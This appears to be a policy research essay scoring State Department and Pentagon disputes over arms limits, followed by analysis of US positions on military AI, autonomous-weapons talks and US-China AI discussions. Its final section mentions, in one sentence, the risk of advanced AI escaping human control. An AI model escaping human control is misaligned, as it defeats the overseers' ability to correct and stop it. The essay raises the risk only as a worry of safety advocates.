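| 1968 | Ban on biological weapons | For | None known | Against | Loss (never reached him) | Nixon gave them up in 1969 | – |
| 1978 | Limits on arms sales | For | ACDA: on the delegation | Unknown; national security adviser against | Loss | Talks ended | – |
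| 1981 | Prompt talks on missiles in Europe | For | None known | Civilians: for delay | Win | 1987 treaty | Yes |
| 1981 | Equal limit on those missiles, above zero | For | Joint Chiefs: for, then against | Civilians: for zero, expecting a refusal | Loss | Moscow later accepted zero | – |
| 1982 | Compromise of 75 launchers each | Cool | ACDA: for | Civilians: against | Loss | Moscow did not support it either | – |
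| 1985–87 | Narrow reading of the ABM Treaty | Accepted the broad reading, resisted acting on it | ACDA's lawyer: for | Civilians: against | Partial win | Narrow reading kept in practice | Yes |
| 1986 | Continued respect for the SALT II limits | For | Joint Chiefs: for | Defense secretary: against | Loss | Limits dropped | – |
| 1988 | No "material breach" finding over the Soviet radar | For | Joint Chiefs: for | Civilians: against | Win | Moscow agreed to dismantle it | Yes |
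| 1993 | Longer pause in nuclear tests | Against | ACDA, Energy, science adviser: for | Secretary against; chairman deferred to Energy | Win | No tests since | Yes |
| 1993 | Openness about sites that could make biological weapons | Against | White House: for | Against | Win | No agreement | No |
| 1995 | Test ban with no exceptions | Reportedly for | JASON scientists: for | Wanted a 500-ton exception, then agreed | Win | Signed, rejected by the Senate, observed anyway | Yes |
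| 1996 | Ban on antipersonnel mines | Bureaus with the Pentagon | UN ambassador, one Pentagon office: for | Joint Chiefs: for keeping smart mines | Partial win | Most dumb mines given up | Yes |
| 1997 | Joining the Ottawa Convention | Divided | Some White House officials: for | Against | Loss | Still outside | – |
| 2001 | Staying in the ABM Treaty | Secretary for more talks; under secretary for leaving | None known | Defense secretary: against | Loss | Left in 2002 | – |

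Some well-known episodes are missing because State and the Pentagon agreed. Both wanted SALT II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START. On cluster munitions, no agency is on record as wanting to join the treaty in 2008. Obama's and Biden's landmine limits are missing because it is unclear whether any agency opposed them when each president decided. Trump's 2025 order on nuclear testing is missing because it is still unresolved.

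Eleven of the 17 disputes took place under Reagan or Clinton, and none after 2001. The record therefore mostly covers years when the government still had a separate arms-control agency.

### Three ways to count

The arms-control side won six of the 17 disputes outright (35 percent) and partly won three more, for a total of nine (53 percent).

State itself clearly opposed the Pentagon in only seven disputes. It won three of them (43 percent): the 1981 decision to open missile talks, the 1988 argument over the Soviet radar and the 1995 test ban. In 1985–87 State opposed the Pentagon on only half the question, and in 1997 it was divided. If those two disputes are included, State won three of nine outright, or 33 percent.

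Eight of the nine gains survived the next change of party, so 47 percent of all disputes ended in a lasting gain. The exception was Clinton's 1993 decision on biological weapons sites, which never led to an agreement. Surviving one change of party is a weak test, though, because the United States later left both the ABM Treaty and the 1987 missile treaty. Trump also canceled both Obama's and Biden's landmine limits. If those limits counted as partial wins, eight of 11 gains would have survived.

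### How much depends on the doubtful cases?

Several cases could reasonably be scored differently. All the agencies had recommended the 1995 test ban by the time Clinton chose it, so it could count as agreement. Two of State's wins set no new limit. Conversely, Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons would be a win if the chairman of the Joint Chiefs counted as an opponent, although he conceded that the military could live without them.

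| Change to the scoring | Outright wins | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| Treat the 1995 test ban as agreement | 5 of 16 | 31% |
| Count the 1993 decision on biological sites as a loss | 5 of 17 | 29% |
| Leave out the 1981 missile talks and the 1988 radar | 4 of 15 | 27% |
| Add the tear gas dispute of the 1990s as a loss | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| Add biological weapons in 1969 and conventional cruise missiles in 1987 as wins | 8 of 19 | 42% |
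| Leave out three uncertain losses (1978, the 1981 missile limit, 2001) | 6 of 14 | 43% |
| All the changes that lower the rate | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| All the changes that raise it | 8 of 16 | 50% |

The arms-control side won at most half the disputes outright, even if every doubtful case is scored in its favor. Its share exceeds half only if partial wins are counted as full ones.

### How certain is the 35 percent?

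Even if every score is right, 17 disputes are too few for a precise rate. A standard way to show this is the 95 percent Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas for small samples. If *p* is the share of wins, *n* the number of disputes and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The arms-control side won six of 17 disputes, which gives an interval of 17 to 59 percent for its chance of winning. If the disputes were independent and each had the same chance of a win, six wins would not be very surprising for any chance in that range. The arms-control side might therefore normally win as few as one dispute in six, or somewhat more than half.

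The real uncertainty is larger, because the disputes are not independent. Three of them are about the same missiles in Europe and involved many of the same people. The 17 are also not a random sample, since they include only disputes that somebody wrote down, remembered or leaked. If officials quietly dropped ten more proposals because they expected to lose, the true rate would be six in 27, or 22 percent. If State quietly won ten more, it would be 16 in 27, or 59 percent.

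The count omits at least one case. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads in the first strategic arms talks. *Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984) attributes this partly to strong opposition from the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs, whose support would have required too many concessions. Gerard Smith, the American negotiator, later regretted that the United States had not seriously tried to get a ban, while Kissinger blamed the Soviets. Counting this case as a loss would lower the arms-control side's success rate to 33 percent.

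### Six explanations

People who worked on or studied these disputes give various reasons for the results. The next table shows how often the arms-control side won at least partially when each reason applied and when it did not.

| Possible reason | Disputes where it applied | Gains there | Gains elsewhere | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president committed to the limit | 1963, 1978, biological sites in 1993, 1995, 1996, 1997 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 11 | Arms sales, 1978 |
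| An ally with its own technical expertise | 1986, 1988, nuclear tests in 1993, 1995 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 13 | SALT II limits, 1986 |
| Compensation for the military or the weapons laboratories | 1963, nuclear tests in 1993, 1995 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 14 | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| A weapon in current war plans or about to enter service (should make a loss likelier) | Non-use promise, all three on missiles in Europe, 1986, 1996, 1997 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 10 | Biological weapons, 1968 |
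| An outside deadline | Nuclear tests in 1993, 1995, 1997 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 14 | Ottawa Convention, 1997 |
| Pressure from Congress | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1985–87, nuclear tests in 1993, 1995, 1996, 1997 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 11 | Ottawa Convention, 1997 |

These judgments were made with the results already known, so small differences mean little. The reasons also overlap. Nearly all the favorable factors were present in the 1993 and 1995 decisions on nuclear tests, and those decisions supply much of the evidence for expertise, compensation and deadlines. Excluding them, the arms-control side still gained something in three of four disputes with pressure from Congress, but in only two of seven over weapons the military was counting on. The evidence is therefore strongest that congressional pressure helped the arms-control side and that the military's reliance on a weapon hurt it.

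**War plans.** The military's need for a weapon may matter even more than the table suggests, because it can prevent a dispute from starting, as it probably did with cluster munitions. The 1968 refusal to discuss biological weapons doesn't fit this explanation well, since the military gave them up a year later. Outcomes may depend heavily on who decides whether a weapon is necessary.

Congress helped the arms-control side more by passing laws than by appealing to the president. Under a 1992 law, nuclear tests would have stopped if Clinton did nothing, and in 1987 Congress blocked tests that went beyond the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. Many members of both houses wanted Clinton to go further on the Ottawa Convention, but their bill never became law and he refused to sign the treaty.

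Officials could also appeal to Congress by leaking, as someone did in 1993 to stop the proposal for one-kiloton tests. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who worked in the White House from 1993 to 1994, thought this was the only recourse for arms-control advocates in the government. But he wrote in *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (1995) that he never leaked anything himself, because it would have given his opponents on the NSC staff a reason to exclude his office. Leaking also required a sympathetic Congress, and the Democrats lost their majorities in November 1994.

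**Expertise.** Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary was a useful ally in 1993 because her department was responsible for the warheads. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, could defer to her without giving up his authority. The retired generals who opposed landmines had at least as much expertise in their field as O'Leary's experts had in theirs, but nobody in the government had to defer to them. Even the right ally may not be enough. In 1986 the Joint Chiefs supported State in keeping to the SALT II limits, but Reagan dropped the limits anyway.

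The arms-control side gained something every time the military or the laboratories received compensation. The gain in 1963 was only partial, though. Kennedy wanted to ban all tests but, according to Miller, settled for less because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs and thought the Senate would follow them. Compensation may work best for an institution that is losing work. A laboratory can replace tests with computers and lasers, but a commander in Korea who gives up mines needs another way to stop soldiers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the pattern worst, because it was one of the largest wins and there is no record of comparable compensation for it.

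Deadlines sometimes helped the arms-control side. Von Hippel complained that the interagency process spent most of its time "reducing good ideas to mush", but he noticed that before a summit the president's staff suddenly wanted bold proposals. At their January 1994 meeting, Clinton and President Yeltsin of Russia promised a joint working group on making nuclear reductions transparent and irreversible. The agencies then had to agree on a position, which they sent to Moscow that December. A deadline also helped remove the "easy-out" clause, which would have let countries leave the test ban after ten years without explanation. According to von Hippel, the administration dropped the clause only on the eve of the 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

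But a deadline only forces a choice. Canada's forced Clinton to decide on the Ottawa Convention, and he decided against it.

A sympathetic president did not guarantee that the arms-control side would prevail. Carter had made restraint in arms sales his own policy, and the Joint Chiefs are not known to have fought the arms-sales talks, but he sided with his national security adviser when the talks threatened his opening to China. Clinton called for eliminating landmines before most of his allies did, then accepted the military's terms. Chester found that the campaign against mines aimed almost entirely at Clinton, reasonably judging him to be the most powerful person in the government and the most sympathetic, but the campaigners never found a department to argue their case inside the government.

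Kohn (2002), a former chief historian of the Air Force, gives a harsher explanation in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States*. He thought Clinton's draft avoidance and an early fight over gay servicemembers had convinced the White House that no issue was worth a conflict with the military. He quotes an unnamed former NSC official who called Clinton "out-and-out afraid of them". Most of Kohn's evidence concerns other subjects, such as budgets and interventions abroad, but the arms-control record is largely consistent with his explanation. Clinton extended the pause in nuclear tests after Powell deferred to O'Leary, and proposed a complete test ban after the chiefs had agreed to it. He refused to join the Ottawa Convention while the chiefs objected.

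Other presidents behaved much the same way. There is no record, for any of the eight lasting gains, that the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs both still objected when the president decided. McNamara supported the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1988 the chiefs sided with State. The chiefs' views on the 1981 missile talks and on how to interpret the ABM Treaty are unclear, so the pattern might have exceptions. Clinton is the only president known to have decided against every agency. He did so in 1993, on biological weapons sites, and the agencies' resistance held up the talks for years afterward.

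### Do officials stand where they sit?

The best-known theory of such disputes is Graham Allison's. His 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, *Essence of Decision*, set out three ways to explain what a government does: as the choice of a single rational actor, as the product of organizations following their routines, or as the result of bargaining among officials. *Rethinking Allison Models* credits him with making explicit the rival explanations that earlier studies had only implied. Morton Halperin, the former Pentagon official who described the 1968 refusal on biological weapons, developed the bargaining idea in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*. In the Center for American Progress's summary, departments and individuals have interests to protect, and these heavily influence policy. A familiar slogan for the theory is "where you stand depends on where you sit," meaning that officials'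 positions depend on the departments they work for.

The slogan that State argues for limits and the Pentagon argues against them fits the Pentagon better than it fits State. State or its secretary clearly favored the limit in only eight of the 17 disputes. A defense secretary or the Joint Chiefs also supported the arms-control side several times.

Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) had already made this objection with other examples. During the missile crisis, the defense secretary was much less eager to use force than the military was. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, he argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives. Officials also carry their views from one department to another. In 1993, State's under secretary for international security was a former Pentagon official, and von Hippel reports that she twice persuaded the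 secretary of state to recommend abolishing ACDA.

Krasner argued more broadly that the president is in charge, because he appoints the department heads, decides whose advice to hear and can dismiss anyone who resists. In his view, departments make policy by themselves only when the president is not paying attention, and blaming them lets elected leaders escape responsibility. This fits the biological weapons case very well, since the question never reached Johnson and the military's objection largely disappeared once Nixon demanded real options. In *Developing a Systematic Decision-Making Framework* (published online in 2011), Rosati also used the first strategic arms talks under Johnson and Nixon to show the limits of the bargaining theory.

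Landmines are harder for Krasner to explain. Clinton was paying attention, wanted a ban and still did not get one. Krasner could answer that Clinton cared more about soldiers' safety or his standing with the military than about the ban. That may be true, but if whatever a president decides is taken to show what he wanted, no case could count against the theory. Kennedy's partial test ban is a better case for judging the theory, because Miller attributes the compromise specifically to the chiefs' ability to influence votes in the Senate, and a president who can replace the chiefs still can't replace senators.

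*Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Jost 2025) reviews newer research on when presidents listen and finds that influence depends on how centralized decisions are and how leaders choose their officials. *Organizing Mistrust* (Tallo 2025) argues that leaders who see themselves as outsiders to the foreign policy establishment distrust it. They tend to shut it out or, if they are politically strong enough, remake it around loyalty to themselves. Nixon shut it out because he feared sabotage. Carter wanted to include State but sometimes went around it when they disagreed, which fits his decision on arms sales. A good argument from State's arms-control officials may therefore matter less than whether the president trusts the department.

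### Which advisers win?

There seems to be no published count of how often State or ACDA beat the Pentagon over arms limits. The closest thing is a study of individual advisers that the political scientist Robert Schub presented in 2023. According to SRH's announcement of the talk, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), Schub and his colleagues randomly sampled from more than 2,000 foreign policy discussions with presidents between 1947 and 1988. They recorded what each adviser recommended and compared which advisers got their way.

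Hawkish advisers had more influence, partly because others, especially conservative presidents, deferred to them. Advisers who prepared more for meetings also had more influence, but these were different people from the hawks. More experience and better social connections did not give advisers more influence.

A random sample is much better evidence than 17 disputes that happened to leave a record. But the study covers foreign policy in general and stops in 1988, before the Clinton-era disputes over nuclear tests and landmines. It also measures people, not departments, so it does not give a success rate for State. If its results carry over to arms control, officials who argue for limits start at a disadvantage because they are usually the less hawkish side, and preparation is their best way to overcome it. O'Leary prepared in 1993 by delaying the decision on nuclear tests so she could study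 it.

### Did a separate agency help?

ACDA was on the arms-control side in six of the 17 disputes. It won two, partly won one and lost three, which is about the same as the overall record. By that measure, having a separate agency made no visible difference.

But in four of those six disputes, State opposed the limit, was lukewarm about it or had accepted the Pentagon's legal argument. Without ACDA, the other agencies might have agreed and the president might never have heard the other side. Both of ACDA's wins, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1993 pause in testing, came in those four disputes, as did its partial win on the ABM Treaty. ACDA's main advantage may have been that it could keep arguing for a position after State had dropped it.

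*Armed for Arms Control?*, a George Washington University dissertation, rates a director's expertise and relationships above an agency's legal powers. It accepts that a specialized agency can supply expertise the rest of the government lacks, but finds that independence guarantees little, particularly when the subject is ideologically charged. Relationships matter especially when presidents dominate the decisions, as they usually have in arms control.

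The dissertation's cases are all negotiations over long-range nuclear weapons, which presidents and their most senior advisers followed closely. A small agency would have had the most trouble being heard in those negotiations, and both of ACDA's wins were on other subjects. The dissertation's emphasis on relationships also seems to conflict with Schub's finding that social connections did not help advisers. The two may be compatible, since being able to telephone the defense secretary is more useful to a director than having many acquaintances.

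Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, compares the Peace Corps with State's human rights bureau, both created to promote an idea. Drezner suggests that a separate agency of this kind is more likely to survive with its mission intact but unlikely to shape policy much, while one inside a larger department is more likely to lose its mission but will have more influence if the mission survives.

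ACDA fits the first half of this only roughly. It usually had limited influence during its 38 years, but it helped win two important disputes, and it was abolished in 1999 when it merged into State. The second half fits 2001 well, when John Bolton, State's under secretary for arms control, wanted to leave the ABM Treaty as much as the defense secretary did. The merger does not fully explain this, since Bush could have appointed someone with the same views to run a separate ACDA. Reagan's White House had earlier chosen an ACDA director partly to restrain a secretary of state it considered too soft on arms control.

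## Where have State and the Pentagon stood on military AI?

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies, suggest targets and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. American diplomats have discussed limits on these uses with other governments for about a decade, and no dispute between State and the Pentagon over those limits has become public. State has led much of the diplomacy, but nearly everything it asked other countries to accept was already Pentagon policy.

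### The Political Declaration

The United States presented its main proposal, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. State's arms-control bureau issued the declaration, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal's account. A revised text followed that November.

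*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the Declaration's revised text and explains it paragraph by paragraph. Shawn Steene, an adviser on autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's policy office, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, an Army legal adviser, did not. They credit civilian and military staff from the State and Defense Departments, along with allies and partners, for their work on it.

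Governments that endorse the Declaration agree to ten measures covering all military AI, from payroll software to weapons. They should make sure they use military AI lawfully, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and train the people who operate it. They should test each system throughout its life and be able to shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to publicize their endorsement, release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the measures, and keep meeting. The Declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons.

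Thirty-two states had endorsed the U.S. declaration on responsible military use of AI by November 1, 2023. The number reached 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and 54 by March 2024 (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). Russia and China did not endorse the declaration.

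State hosted the endorsers' first meeting that March, and 60 countries sent delegates. Mallory Stewart, State's assistant secretary for arms control, opened it, and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, closed it. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that the agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach, including its online toolkit for responsible AI. The delegates formed three working groups, and the United States and Bahrain took the most technical one, on testing, clearly defined uses and safeguards against failure.

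### Did State win a limit the Pentagon had not adopted?

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department first issued it in 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023, three weeks before State issued the Declaration.

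The Directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The reviewers are under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so State has no vote. Operators must have adequate training and controls that are "readily understandable" to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

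The reviews may be less strict than they sound. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that high-level officials can waive them "in cases of urgent military need". It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one.

In 2020, during Trump's first term, the Pentagon had also adopted five ethics principles for all its AI. Together with a few other policies, the principles and the Directive cover almost everything in the Declaration:

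| Measure in the Declaration | Earlier Pentagon policy |
|---|---|
| Armed forces adopt principles for responsible AI | Ethics principles |
| Steps such as legal reviews to keep use lawful | Law of war directive |
| Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapons only |
| Minimize unintended bias | Ethics principles |
| Staff exercise appropriate care | Ethics principles; 2022 responsible AI strategy |
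| Defense staff can audit methods and data | Ethics principles |
| Users understand a system's limits | Directive 3000.09 |
| Explicit, well-defined uses | Ethics principles |
| Testing throughout a system's life | Ethics principles; Directive 3000.09 |
| Ability to detect failures and shut a system down | Ethics principles; Directive 3000.09 |

Steene and Jenks write that the measure on bias comes from the ethics principles, and they give the Directive's reviews as an example of senior oversight. Shared wording shows the source of other measures. For example, the phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" is in both the Declaration and the 2020 principles.

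State's most likely gain is in senior oversight. The Directive's reviews apply to autonomous weapons, while the Declaration calls for oversight of any military AI with "high-consequence applications". That would include software that recommends targets to an officer who then decides whether to strike. But the Declaration says only that senior officials should oversee such systems "effectively and appropriately". It names no reviewer and requires no approval, so a government could claim to comply without changing anything.

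The Declaration sets a weaker standard than the Directive on the use of force because it doesn't require human judgment. The February version mentioned "appropriate levels of human judgment" and included a call for governments to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text has neither passage. Allies helped shape the Declaration, so the cuts may have been made to win more endorsements. The public record doesn't show who asked for them or whether State and the Pentagon disagreed about them.

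There is no other sign of a quarrel over the drafting. In a joint interview with Mortelmans after the 2024 meeting, Stewart called the Pentagon's experience "invaluable". But two officials promoting a shared project were unlikely to air their differences, and disputes among their staffs could take decades to become public, as several Cold War disputes did.

For now, State and the Pentagon seem to have agreed on the Declaration, as they did on New START, so it counts as neither a win nor a loss for State. State got 53 other governments to endorse safeguards that the American military already had. That could have made those governments' forces more careful with AI, and it required very little of the Pentagon.

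### What happened after Biden left office

The Declaration's meetings and working groups stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. It warned that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology and American "warfighters".

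The summit series that began in The Hague met in Spain in February 2026. About a third of the countries attending agreed to a declaration on governing military AI, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that both sent much smaller delegations than they had to the previous summit in South Korea.

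The Pentagon was also loosening its approach. Its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, quoted by Just Security, called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and accepted "any lawful use" of AI.

On June 5 Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum to speed up military and intelligence agencies' use of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the memorandum as reversing several of Biden's oversight requirements. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as one of two June directives that showed more caution about advanced AI than Trump's earlier policy. The two descriptions are compatible, since a government can want tighter control over AI companies and fewer restrictions on its own forces.

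Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons faster, compressed their testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel approved rules that summer. The Directive's definitions had also come up in a February dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which did not want its models to run fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating those definitions without starting over.

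The revision was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version appears to have been published. If the Pentagon weakens the Directive, the Declaration will do little to prevent it, because its wording is looser and nobody can enforce it.

### The autonomous weapons talks before November 2026

Members of the CCW, the consensus forum that earlier failed to agree on cluster munitions, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. A group of government experts has done most of the work since 2017. The United States has taken part throughout and has opposed a treaty under Biden and both Trump administrations.

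The United States' reasons have been fairly constant. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US working paper for the group of experts, argued that the law of war already provided "a robust and coherent system of regulation" and that the group did not need to define the weapons. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding agreement, because governments still disagreed on basic questions.

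The Biden administration did shift a little on definitions. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States acknowledged that governments were reaching different conclusions partly because they had different weapons in mind. It and several allies also proposed "draft articles" that listed prohibitions and other measures based on existing law. For example, the articles would ban weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which existing law already bans.

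The second Trump administration initially kept this approach. In October 2025, the month it voted against the resolution on military AI, the United States (2025) told the UN that the expert group was "the best forum" for autonomous weapons. It welcomed Czechia, which had just joined ten other countries in endorsing the draft articles, and encouraged more to follow.

In September 2026, the expert group held its last session under its existing mandate. A senior diplomat quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Most countries at the meeting supported a draft text that might lead to negotiations, but two diplomatic sources said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Washington had also formally asked at least six countries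 to support its position, which one diplomat took as a sign that the Americans still wanted a consensus. The group then adopted a much weaker report and left the next steps to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November.

### What the Review Conference decided

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the conference to open negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The leading proposal was for a legally binding protocol by 2028. About 100 countries favored binding rules soon, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

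The United States had set out its alternative in a working paper on November 4. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes from it at length. Washington wanted the expert group to spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. It argued that:

- governments could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changed
- a treaty would create separate legal rules for the countries that ratified it
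- nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious
- autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians compared with weapons that lack it

A serious weakness of the first argument is that governments can also abandon non-binding rules quickly. The Political Declaration's meetings had stopped about two years after its launch. The last argument is plausible for a weapon that recognizes a tank and avoids the bus beside it. It is less convincing for the weapons the UN human rights chief wants to ban, which are those that select people as targets or whose behavior their users cannot predict.

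The conference began on November 16 and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. It agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with a target of 2028. The result keeps the treaty supporters' target date but leaves open whether the instrument will be binding:

| Question | American position | Main treaty proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do next | More work by the expert group | Negotiate a protocol | "Elaborate" an instrument |
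| How long to take | Five years | Until 2028 | Until 2028 |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Binding | Undecided |
| New prohibitions | Not shown to be necessary | Expected | Undecided |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the closed-door drafting from the point of view of a group that wants a treaty. By Friday the proposed "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", and later that night it became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. Delegates spent much of the last night on the difference between "negotiate" and "elaborate". At about 2 a.m. the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30.

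Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in the headline, but the details of those last hours point mainly to Russia. Farge also attributes the weakened outcome to Russian opposition. The United States had worked against a binding mandate for months, but it is unclear whether it would have blocked the 2 a.m. text on its own, because Russia's refusal meant it never had to decide.

Supporters of a treaty called the result disappointing, and activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) accused the major military powers of blocking stronger language. The Swiss chair considered it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The Americans kept a non-binding outcome possible but got only two of the five years they had asked for. They can still veto a binding outcome because the conference kept the consensus rule. Some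 observers now want to move the talks elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions.

### Who set the American position?

State's diplomats present the U.S. position in Geneva, but the Pentagon has supplied much of its content. The United States (2020) told the expert group that the Directive's definitions captured the most important issues about autonomous weapons, and referred delegates to its 2017 working paper, which reproduced those definitions. The Pentagon's general counsel keeps that paper on its website. In its 2023 reply to Breaking Defense, State offered the Political Declaration, which rested on Pentagon policies, as the alternative to a treaty.

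State may have done more than relay the Pentagon's position. A diplomat looking for an American definition would naturally use the one the military already follows. State's lawyers may have agreed with the Pentagon that existing law was enough, as the department's legal adviser did on cluster munitions in 2009. No office at State is known to have wanted to go further, though official statements would rarely reveal an office that had argued for more and lost.

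The White House probably had more to do with what changed in 2026 than either department did. Presidents of both parties had already opposed a treaty. By then, Trump's administration had also voted against the UN resolution on military AI, skipped the declaration in Spain and ordered the military to adopt AI faster. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a shift from multilateral leadership under Biden to a more isolationist policy, although both administrations had competition with China in mind. The harder line in Geneva fits that policy, but no document yet shows who ordered it.

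In 2025 State merged the bureau that had run the Political Declaration into a larger Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. The merged bureau reports to Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, who also oversees a new bureau for emerging threats, including those from AI.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The language on nuclear weapons that had disappeared from the Political Declaration soon reappeared in other international statements. In September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a plan at the second military AI summit, in Seoul. China refused, mainly because the plan called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that their countries should develop military AI carefully.

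China had therefore agreed with Biden to something close to what it had just rejected in a larger group. It may have objected to the exact wording or to signing a multilateral text, or preferred to affirm the principle directly with the United States. The Lima statement required no change from the Pentagon, which had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. The statement also had no means of verification. When Mexico introduced a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in October 2025, no nuclear-armed state supported it.

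The White House and the State Department jointly conducted the first formal American talks with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Treasury became much more prominent in the talks in 2026. According to Axios, a summit that September produced an AI dialogue between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them.

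Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. The outlet also reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's announcement of a military commitment suggests that the Treasury, not State or the Pentagon, leads the talks.

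Taken literally, Bessent's version would be stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. It would then be the first limit on military AI that the United States had accepted beyond the Pentagon's own rules. But "involved" could also mean that an officer switched the weapon on, and the Pentagon would not have to change anything. Without a text, other governments cannot tell which meaning the two presidents intended, or whether they intended the same one.

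## What does the record predict for AI safety advocates?

AI safety advocates want governments to reduce the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Most of what they now want from the US government concerns the companies that build the most powerful, or "frontier", models, and the State Department would decide almost none of it.

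### What advocates want and who would decide it

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". By early August, 1,324 people had signed it (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, which AI systems increasingly carry out. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as preparation in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the request the same way.

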